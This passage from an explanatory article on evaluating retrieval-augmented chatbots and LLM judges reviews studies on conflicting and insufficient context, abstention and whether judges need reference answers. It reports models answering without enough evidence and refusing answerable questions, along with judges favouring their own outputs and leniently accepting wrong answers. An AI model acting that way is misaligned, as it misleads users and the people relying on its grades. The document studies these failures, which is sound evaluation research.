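| Opinions or research findings differ | 115 | Present the views neutrally |
| Some sources are outdated | 62 | Use the latest information |
| Some sources are wrong | 5 | Ignore the unreliable source |

Telling a model the true cause made its responses about 24 percentage points more likely to follow the suitable pattern, but identifying the cause automatically is hard. The most accurate model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 70% right. No system handled wrong sources well, but this is weak evidence because the test portion had only four such cases.

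A judge doesn't need to be told which source is right to check whether an answer reports a conflict between sources. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), the judge receives the contradictory context, the question and the answer. It awards a point only if the answer describes the contradiction, so a vague reply about insufficient information gets no point. The same check would work for the shop's two return limits, but someone still has to find out which limit applies.

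### Missing information

Models often answer questions even when the documents they are given don't contain enough evidence. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 30% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

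Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline a question. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions.

A grounding check should catch answers that invent details missing from the context. It won't catch the bot telling a customer that a sale item has a 30-day return period, because the page gives 30 days and doesn't mention the exception for sale items.

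### When is a correct but unsupported answer a failure?

Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when a judge rated the context insufficient. Many of these answers probably came from training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or combined a fragment of the context with something the model had learned, and some reflected mistakes by the judge.

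Whether such an answer should count as a failure depends on the system's purpose. It should count if the builders told the system to use only its documents, or if users rely on the links to verify what they read. A lucky guess should also count, because the same behaviour will produce wrong answers later. Answers based on common knowledge or simple inferences usually shouldn't count, unless the rules forbid them. If the shop's bot answers "60 days" from a file with a 30-day limit, and the shop has in fact moved to 60, the answer should count as a failure and someone should update the file.

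Correct answers with incomplete support are common in at least one widely used product. At The New York Times's request, Oumi, a start-up that makes a detector for unsupported claims, audited AI Overviews in October 2025 and February 2026. It searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a public set of hard factual questions with reference answers. One judge compared each Overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's detector compared every claim with the text that Google cited. Combining the published rates gives roughly this breakdown:

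| Date and underlying model | Correct, fully supported | Correct, not fully supported | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Gemini 2 | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| February 2026, Gemini 3 | 40% | 51% | 9% |

Overviews became more accurate while their support got worse, so a team tracking only one of the two metrics would have missed one of these changes. However, a single unsupported detail is enough to put an Overview in the middle column, even if the sources support its answer to the question. By February, the sources supported 67% of individual claims.

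Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a version of SimpleQA that Google had checked are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on the original. The support figures seem less certain than the accuracy figures. Oumi checked only a small sample by hand and has a commercial interest in the detector. It also compared claims only with the fragments that Google cited, although Google's system may have used more of each page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that 11% of 98,020 claims from trending searches in March and April 2026 lacked support in the cited pages, a much lower rate than Oumi's. The different questions and the use of whole pages could each explain part of the gap.

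### Separating retrieval from the generator's behaviour

Neither an accuracy score nor a grounding score shows whether a system declines to answer when it should. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, propose a model that does, using four yes-or-no variables:

- R, retrieval success: the retrieved context contains everything needed to answer.
- A, abstention: the generator (the language model that writes the answer) declines to answer.
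- T, task success: the answer is correct.
- G, generator success: the generator behaves as it should, given what it received.

An abstention can't be a correct answer, so T = 0 whenever A = 1. The generator succeeds if it abstains after failed retrieval or answers correctly after successful retrieval:

G = (R = 0 and A = 1) or (R = 1 and A = 0 and T = 1)

The model follows the order of events. Retrieval succeeds or fails, the generator decides whether to answer, and any answer is right or wrong:

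P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

This takes five probabilities. One is the rate of retrieval success. The others are the rate of abstention and the accuracy of the answers given, each measured separately after successful and failed retrieval. Generator success then follows:

P(G = 1) = P(R = 0) × P(A = 1 | R = 0) + P(R = 1) × P(A = 0 | R = 1) × P(T = 1 | A = 0, R = 1)

Von Däniken and colleagues applied the model to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. Hybrid retrieval, which combines keyword search with search by meaning, found both paragraphs for only 20.7% of questions. Qwen3.5 9B abstained on 46.3% of questions when retrieval failed and 3.6% when it succeeded, and 67.8% of the answers it gave after successful retrieval were correct. Generator success counts abstentions after failed retrieval and correct answers after successful retrieval,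 so it is 0.793 × 0.463 + 0.207 × 0.964 × 0.678, or about 0.50.

Apertus 8B had almost the same task success, 0.304 against Qwen's 0.329, but its generator success was only 0.138 against 0.503. Converting the published probabilities into outcomes per 1,000 questions shows why (the counts are rounded):

| Outcome | Apertus | Qwen3.5 | Generator success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval succeeded, correct answer | 107 | 135 | Yes |
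| Retrieval succeeded, wrong answer | 99 | 64 | No |
| Retrieval succeeded, abstained | 1 | 7 | No |
| Retrieval failed, abstained | 31 | 367 | Yes |
| Retrieval failed, correct answer | 197 | 194 | No |
| Retrieval failed, wrong answer | 565 | 232 | No |

Apertus gave 664 wrong answers and Qwen 296. A shop would much prefer Qwen, although the two are nearly level on correct answers.

The exact values of generator success are less reliable than the contrast between them. The graders required an exact match with the reference, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently. Retrieval counted as a failure if either of the two paragraphs was missing, but in about 70% of failures the retriever had found one of them. Qwen answered correctly 49% of the time with one paragraph and 24% with neither, which suggests that one was sometimes enough.

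Using a benchmark's list of relevant documents to decide whether retrieval succeeded can produce wrong scores, because the list can mislabel useful pages. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose. A retrieved page explained that the meters' enzyme is specific to glucose, but the benchmark had listed that page as irrelevant. A model that answered from the page would lose credit, while one that refused would gain it.

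With the weakest retriever, the main judge found the answer in 28% of the contexts that contained none of the documents listed in the benchmark. With the strongest, it found the answer in 72%, because a good retriever finds useful pages that the benchmark's makers missed. The judge was given the reference answer and could have been too lenient, but a separate check supports its verdicts. A small Qwen model answered 62–67% of the questions correctly from the contexts the judge had accepted, compared with 1% without documents. A team that wants to measure R should therefore have someone read the retrieved text instead of matching document names.

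### Which labels to buy

Von Däniken and colleagues also asked which human annotations are most useful on a limited budget. They started with 100 questions labelled for both retrieval and task success, then simulated adding labels for up to 500 more. Abstentions needed no human labelling, because a program could recognise the fixed phrase the generators used.

Retrieval labels gave the most information about generator success (G). The table shows this gain in bits. The last row divides the published gain by two, because labelling a question for both takes two labels.

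| Label | Qwen3.5 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success | 0.345 | 0.284 |
| Task success | 0.154 | 0.200 |
| Both, per label | 0.263 | 0.245 |

This follows from the definition of G. Once we know R and A, we need T only if retrieval succeeded and the generator answered. If we know T and A instead, a wrong answer is always a generator failure, but we still need R to tell whether a correct answer was supported or an abstention was justified.

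Estimating task success, by contrast, calls for task labels rather than retrieval labels. With 500 extra labels for Qwen, the 95% interval for task success was 0.075 wide if all of them were task labels and 0.150 if all were retrieval labels. A shop should therefore pay people to check answers if it wants to know how often customers get the right one, but should first have them check the retrieved passages if it wants to know whether its bot answers and declines at the right times. Adding an LLM judge's noisy labels to the human ones barely improved either estimate.

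### Can a judge tell whether the context is sufficient?

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the shop's outdated document still counts as sufficient. The page without the sale-item exception also counts, unless it contains some sign that exceptions exist.

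This definition lets a judge work from the question and context alone. On 115 difficult cases with human labels, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate when its prompt included one worked example, and 87% without it. An entailment model that also received the reference answer reached 83%. With so few cases, the 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Later results show lower agreement. In *SkillPager* (2026), which tests the retrieval of instructions for agents, a judge agreed with people on 82% of 96 cases (kappa 0.65). In half of these cases, the judge's three runs had disagreed, so ordinary cases may be easier.

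Chen and colleagues set a harder test using matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence. For the question "When was Parasite's director born?", the sufficient version has one passage naming the director and a second giving his year of birth. The insufficient version replaces the second passage with one about the film winning an award. Using the prompt from Joren and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784 across six datasets, where chance is 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, this score equals balanced accuracy with every pair weighted equally. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.540 with the same prompt. A specialised scorer that combines three small models beat both, at 0.837.

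Test scores depend heavily on the choice of test cases. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the insufficient cases used unrelated questions, but 0.573 when they used unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. A shop testing a sufficiency judge should therefore include near misses, such as the clothes policy for a question about headphones.

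Unrelated documents are still useful for catching a judge that is far too lenient, and they need almost no human labelling. Kochergin and Konovalov paired questions with documents retrieved for other conversations. Their two larger judges accepted 0% and 4% of these contexts as sufficient, but four smaller ones accepted between 7% and 31%.

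## Can a judge grade correctness without an answer key?

A judge with neither documents nor a reference answer must work out the right answer itself, so its grading depends on its own knowledge and reasoning.

Suppose a judge works out its own answers to 100 exam questions, each with one right answer, and gets 90 right. It accepts a bot's answer only if that answer matches its own.

| Questions | Number | Judge's verdict on the bot's answer | Is the verdict right? |
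|---|---|---|---|
| Judge knows the answer | 90 | Accepts right answers, rejects wrong ones | Yes |
| Judge is wrong, bot is right | 4 | Rejects | No |
| Judge and bot make the same mistake | 3 | Accepts | No |
| Judge and bot make different mistakes | 3 | Rejects | Yes |

This judge would agree with a human grader on 93% of all the answers, but on only 30% of the answers to the ten questions it got wrong. It also can't recognise a bot that is better than itself, because on those ten questions it marks correct answers as wrong and answers that repeat its own mistakes as correct.

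Real LLM judges are more flexible than this. They can follow the reasoning in an answer and revise their judgments, so experiments are needed to measure how much a judge's own ability limits its grading.

### BFF-Bench: questions the judge can and can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues designed their test of 200 questions and 1,200 labelled responses to measure this. The 160 business and finance questions form the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench). These questions come in pairs. One pair asks how an accounting standard treats leases of low-value items, and then what expense a company should record for telephones it leased in April. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and verify.

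The other 40 questions are maths and reasoning problems from MT-Bench, which came with references written by GPT-4. Of these references, 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning to reach the right answer. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, because of a missing minus sign. The area is 3, so a judge relying on this reference would have marked a correct answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues corrected the references before using them.

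The labellers marked each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and a single wrong step made a response incorrect. Some responses got no clear verdict. In the released labels, for example, one GPT-4o answer about pension plans has one "correct" and two "not sure". Krumdick and colleagues left out these responses, 14% of the total, so their results cover the clearer cases.

Five of the six models that had answered the questions also acted as judges. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. In one task, the judge marked a single response correct or incorrect. In the other, it saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and chose which was correct. It did this twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and the result counted as a tie if it chose different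 responses.

The table shows kappa for the task with two responses, separating the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it hadn't.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
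| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. If it never called a tie, a kappa of 0.16 would mean it chose the correct response in 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

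With the human reference for the questions it had failed, GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.83 on the same pairs. This suggests that the judge had mainly lacked the right answer. Those questions were probably harder in other ways too, but the improvement makes it less likely that difficulty alone made their answers hard to grade.

Asking judges to write their own reference answers first helped all five on the questions they could answer, but none on the questions they couldn't. Four did slightly worse on the questions they couldn't answer, perhaps because writing down a wrong answer commits a judge to it, although most of these drops are within the margin of error. When the judges marked single responses, GPT-4o's kappa across all questions rose from 0.47 to 0.52 with its own references and to 0.68 with human references. A team without an answer key also can't tell which of the judge's references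 are wrong.

Giving the judge a good reference helped more than using a better judge. With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had a kappa of 0.63 on single responses, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them.

The design somewhat favours the human references, because the labellers were told to grade as if the reference were right, even if they found a mistake in it. At least one published reference contains a small error. It gives a ratio as 33.24% when its own figures give 33.26%, although both round to 33%.

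These numbers come from the paper's April 2026 revision and differ somewhat from those in the first version, published in March 2025. Both versions test models from 2024.

### Does a person have to write the reference?

Krumdick and colleagues also tried GPT-4o's answers as references, using only those that people had marked correct. The next table compares these answers with other references on the same questions, for all five judges together.

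| Reference in the judge's prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, marked correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The gap between the top two rows is within the margin of error, and the labelling instructions favoured the human-written references. So a reference's correctness seems to matter much more than whether a person wrote it. A team could save a lot of writing by checking a model's answers instead of writing its own. However, this comparison includes only questions that GPT-4o got right. Someone still has to supply the answer when the model gets a question wrong, and those are the questions where a judge most needs a correct reference.

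Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with no reference. The wrong references had been edited to reach a different final answer in the same style as the originals, and they led judges to reject correct responses. A reference from an unrelated question did not have this effect, presumably because its irrelevance was easy to detect. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a wrong reference. In one case the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct response. It was the only judge observed doing this.

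If a team generates references with a model and doesn't check them, some will improve the judge's grading and others will make it worse. At an error rate like that of the original MT-Bench references, more than a third would be faulty.

### Self-preference

Krumdick and colleagues measured self-preference, the bias of judges towards their own output, by comparing how often models accepted their own wrong responses and those of other models. On average, the models accepted their own more often under every type of reference. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own. Human references narrowed the gap and also reduced errors overall.

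The simple judge in the exam example would show the same bias without any favouritism, despite the name. A model that misunderstands an accounting rule will probably misapply it both when answering and when grading, and so mark its own wrong answer correct. A preference for its own style could add to this, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. The distinction matters when a team chooses a judge, because using a different model should help with a preference for style but won't help with mistakes that both models make.

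Checked references may not remove the bias either. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge prefers its own responses more strongly when it works from its own references, so it seems unwise to have GPT-4o grade its own responses against a key it wrote. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 decisions from experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting on whether responses met specific criteria. They also designed their judges to reduce self-preference.

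### Do newer judges still need the key?

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran experiments in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings.

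That 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't indicate what a typical team would see. Reversed verdicts also aren't necessarily better, since a judge might copy a bad reference. Kranti and Vajjala therefore compared some of the changes with human labels and found that people generally agreed with the new verdicts.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) reports a test that includes a frontier model. The test used 755 questions about the research literature on perovskite solar cells. Some questions ask for the highest value reported for a type of cell, and others for the median across many papers or the trend over several years. A program calculated every correct answer from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, answered each question, and only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers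 were correct.

Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models graded the answers under three conditions. They saw the question and answer alone, with the material the system had retrieved, or with the computed answer and the rule for how close an answer had to be.

| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported (true value 20.4%) |
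|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
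| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |

When given the computed answer, Opus graded almost perfectly. Without it, Opus agreed with the key on 84.9% of answers, but a program that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.6%. Opus rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, so it wasn't especially lenient. The two small judges were far more lenient, and both estimated the systems' accuracy at more than twice its true value.

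The retrieved material barely helped Opus because a judge can't work out a median across hundreds of papers from eight passages. On questions comparing materials or tracking trends, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the answer key and 0.90 or more with it. Context is much more useful when it contains the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on questions with a single right answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference answer, 0.852 with the source knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the source. They note that the reference helps partly because a correct answer simply repeats it.

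With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, but only because two large errors nearly cancelled out. The published rates imply that it rejected about 307 correct answers and accepted about 321 wrong ones. A team checking only the total would have concluded that the judge was accurate.

Rankings were also less accurate without the answer key. One of the six systems could query the database, and it was right 52.6% of the time. Without the key, Opus put that system's accuracy at 66.4% and accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with only 6–11% for the systems that retrieved text, perhaps because a precise figure from a database looks more trustworthy.

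The small judges ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-14B had written those answers itself, so self-preference may have contributed. But self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B hadn't written them and accepted 91.3% of them.

Part of the difference between the conditions may come from the scoring rule, which the judges saw only alongside the computed answer. For instance, a median counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, and a maximum counted only if the answer cited the right paper. A judge without the rule could reject an answer the rule allowed. This seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 0.982 to 0.557, but Han and colleagues don't report a condition in which judges saw the rule but not the computed answer.

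### Is checking easier than solving?

There is a good argument that the need for answer keys should shrink. Current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o couldn't, so as judges they will less often have to grade questions they can't answer themselves. They may also be able to check answers they couldn't have found. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

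How far this argument goes depends on the question:

| Task | What a judge must do to check an answer | Easier than answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Find two factors of 8,051 | Multiply them | Yes, much |
| Prove a theorem | Follow every step and notice any gap | Often |
| Find the median efficiency of a type of solar cell | Collect the records and calculate the median | No |
| Tell a customer the shop's current return window | Look up the terms now in force | No |

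For the last two tasks, the judge would have to do the same work as the system it is grading. If it can query the database or check the shop's live policy, it can work out the answer, but it is then creating its own answer key from reliable data.

A sufficiently capable model can answer the finance questions in BFF-Bench from the question and general knowledge. Even some of the 2024 judges showed a modest ability to check answers to questions they couldn't solve. Without a reference, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 on questions they had failed, so they picked the correct response more often than chance. Phi 4 showed no such ability.

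A judge also catches more errors when it can see how a system reached its answer. When Han and colleagues showed Opus the database queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers based on them, down from 46.6% without them. For example, it detected that a query had calculated a mean when the question asked for a median. When it had the computed answer, it accepted only 0.8% of wrong answers.

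### Grading proofs with and without a solution

A judge should be able to grade proofs without an answer key, because a complete proof contains all the reasoning the judge needs to check. *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a 2026 paper on research-level mathematics, reproduces a prompt that gives the judge only the problem and the proof, and asks for a list of errors and a score from 0 to 7.

A judge's ability seems to matter a good deal when it has no answer key. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports that cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than frontier models in a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*

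Grayzel tested the other case, in which the judge also gets a correct solution. The proofs answer problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had graded each one from 0 to 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. These are the results for 200 proofs:

| Judge, with a reference solution | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.716 | $0.32 |
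| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 0.840 | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| A program that fails every proof | 0.715 | 0 | $0 |

The two cheap judges did about as well as the expensive ones. GPT-OSS's lead isn't meaningful, because its score comes from the best of four runs that averaged 0.851. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution leaves the judge with less to work out, much as human references let a small Qwen model outperform GPT-4o on the finance questions.

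That explanation is plausible but unproven. Grayzel didn't run the same judges without the solution, so the comparison depends on two separate studies. The solar-cell results also show that a reference doesn't always make up for a weaker judge. Even with the computed answer, Qwen3-14B had a kappa of only 0.673, compared with 0.982 for Opus.

None of these judges can certify that a proof is correct. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three cheap judges all passed it. Experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. If a proof has to be right, a team can have it written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically. A person then only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

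Testing how well a judge checks proofs requires labelled errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of mathematics papers with known mistakes. A second model compares the locations of the errors a proof checker reports with those of the known mistakes. If a known mistake is in a theorem's proof, a checker can get credit for objecting to a different step of the same proof, so a match in location doesn't always mean the checker found the mistake.

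Judges may still need an answer key as models improve, because the tests may get harder too. A benchmark that every model solves can't show which models are better, so evaluators have a reason to move on to questions that the newest models get wrong. A judge from the same generation will probably struggle with many of those questions. Teams may therefore be able to drop the answer key for routine questions well before they can drop it for the questions that distinguish the best systems.

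### Finding out whether a judge needs the key

Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge with references on a sample before using it without them. The shop could write reference answers for 50 customer questions, have the judge grade the bot's answers with and without the references, and ask staff to read every answer whose verdict changed. If adding the references mostly changes verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and staff agree with those changes, the judge is too generous without them.

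If few verdicts changed, that would be reassuring only for questions like those in the sample. Testing a judge on fifty questions about how to find an order number would show little about how well it understands the returns policy. The sample should include questions the judge is likely to get wrong, such as those about terms the shop has recently changed or terms that differ from what most shops offer. Staff should also read some of the answers on which the two verdicts agree, because a judge can be wrong both times.

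## When does a reference answer help a judge, and when does it mislead it?

A reference answer is most useful when a question has one right answer, because any answer that disagrees with the reference must then be wrong. If a customer asks how long a shop accepts returns and the reference is "30 days", the judge can reject "60 days" without knowing anything else about the shop.

Other tasks have many acceptable outputs. If the customer asks for a short summary of the returns policy, one good summary might mention the deadline and the condition of the goods, and another might mention the deadline and the refund. Either could serve as the reference, and the differences between them aren't errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that a wrong reference can be worse than none. On tasks like this, a correct reference can also make a judge worse.

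### A correct summary that misleads the judge

Kumar and colleagues tested this on the FRANK news summaries. The dataset also has a human-written summary of each article, which served as the reference. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag sentences with factual errors in 310 summaries.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
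| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |

(The 95% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

The reference could not replace the article. Giving the judge both more than doubled the false alarms, which undid most of the article's benefit. Two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

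Kumar and colleagues believe the problem is that good summaries select different facts. Suppose the reference summary of the shop's policy is "You can return unworn items within 30 days of delivery." The bot's summary adds that the shop pays refunds within 5 working days. The policy supports this, but the reference doesn't mention refunds, so a judge that treats the reference as its evidence will flag the added sentence as unsupported.

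This doesn't explain why the judge kept flagging true sentences when it also had the article. The authors' interpretation is that the judge relied mainly on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for a passage that may not exist. They measured only that the false-alarm rate with both texts (70%) was closer to the rate with the reference alone (85%) than to the rate with the article alone (31%). A more direct test would check whether the wrongly flagged sentences were mostly about facts missing from the reference.

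On HaluEval's single-answer questions, by contrast, the judge's balanced accuracy was higher with the reference than with the source knowledge (0.919 against 0.852). Most of the difference came from the judge rejecting fewer correct answers (4% against about 15%). But these correct answers repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept, so the share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison. That share was only slightly higher with the reference (88% against 85%). Giving the judge both raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 over the knowledge alone, so the two didn't interfere here.

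Even when a question has a single right answer, a reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which even strong judges often failed to grade by the reference after it was swapped for a different answer. The swaps were artificial, but a shop with unusual terms could have a similar problem if the judge grades by the usual ones instead.

Kumar and colleagues recommend against giving judges a reference as evidence on open-ended tasks, but results from one judge on one set of news summaries are limited support for such a broad rule.

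### References that help on open-ended tasks

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their 11 judges, open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, saw an instruction and two outputs and had to choose the output that people had preferred. Each judge made every choice twice, with the order of the outputs swapped the second time. Most of the datasets had no human-written references, so GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote them.

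| Dataset | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (instructions) | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (instructions designed to be hard for judges) | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries that must follow instructions) | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| HREF (mixed instructions) | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 79.1% |

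Some of these gains depend on the prompts. Another prompt without a reference reached 76.5% on MT-Bench, almost the same as the best result with a reference. An older prompt that included GPT-4o's references, but gave little guidance on how to use them, averaged only 74.0%.

The references mostly helped weaker judges. Mistral-Nemo's average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, but Llama 3.1 70B's barely changed (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell slightly. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker judge. A team that can afford the stronger model would probably do better to use it as the judge.

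Human editing of reference answers slightly improved accuracy even for strong judges. On LLMBar-Adversarial, GPT-4o was 85.4% accurate without references, 86.8% with references it wrote itself and 88.4% after people edited the references. Editing also improved the other three judges' results by just under 2 percentage points each.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies probably measure different things. Shi and colleagues needed their judges to pick the better of two outputs, while Kumar and colleagues needed theirs to decide whether each sentence was true to an article. A reference that leaves out a true fact can make a judge wrong about a sentence without changing which output it would pick.

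Two bots answer a question covered by the short reference about unworn items and 30 days. One answers "30 days, with a refund within 5 working days", and the other answers "60 days". A judge checking claims against the reference may wrongly flag the refund time, which the reference doesn't mention. A judge choosing between the answers should still pick the first bot, because only the second contradicts the reference.

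Shi and colleagues prompt the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This might help it choose the more focused of two answers, but it would be a bad instruction for a judge looking for unsupported sentences.

References also help when judges score outputs separately. Shi and colleagues had judges rate each output from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-scoring output as the judge's choice. References raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A judge that scored every output one point too low would have been just as accurate on this test, but that error would matter a great deal to a shop that wants to know what share of its bot's answers are acceptable.

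The two studies also used different judges, prompts and human labels, and neither tried both tasks on the same data. They come closest on summaries, where the evidence is mixed. References raised accuracy by 3.5 points on InstruSum. But *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models that also describes how the HREF benchmark was built, found no benefit from human-written references when judges compared summaries or brainstorming answers. The benchmark gives its judge references for only 7 of its 11 task types. *HREF* (2024) adds that people agree less with each other on open-ended tasks, which limits how well any judge can match them.

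A reference summary may therefore help a shop choose between two versions of a bot. A judge checking a summary for false statements should have the policy itself, and giving it a reference summary as well seems risky.

### Grammar corrections: when different doesn't mean wrong

A program that compares an output with a reference accepts fewer alternatives than a judge does. In grammar correction, "people suffer" and "people are suffering" can both be valid, but a standard metric counts one as an error if the reference contains the other.

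*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 cases where a fine-tuned GPT-4o's correction differed from the reference. Two other language models compared each correction with the reference, and two people decided the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's correction was better in 36% of cases, equally valid in 38% and worse in 26%, so a mismatch with the reference wasn't an error in at least 74% of cases.

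Language models alone decided 64% of the cases, and they judged the correction at least as good as the reference in 69% of those. People did so in 82% of the cases they decided, which suggests that the models didn't overrate another model's work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cases that divided the models were probably closer calls.

The 74% applies only to corrections that differed from the reference, so it doesn't mean most of the metric's verdicts were wrong. But rejecting valid corrections can lower a system's score substantially. Labib and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores rose by 20–40 points when the references were adjusted to accept any valid correction.

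### Using several references

Adding more references to make up for one that is too narrow may not help much. Shi and colleagues had judges compare two outputs several times, using a different reference each time, and then took a majority vote. This raised average accuracy on four datasets from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references in the same prompt gave 76.2% or 74.8%, depending on the instructions, which was worse than using one.

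In those tests, the judge chose the better output, a task where gaps in a reference matter less. Extra references might help more when a judge checks individual sentences, since together they would cover more of the article. But the article itself already covers everything, so extra references make most sense when there is no source to show the judge.

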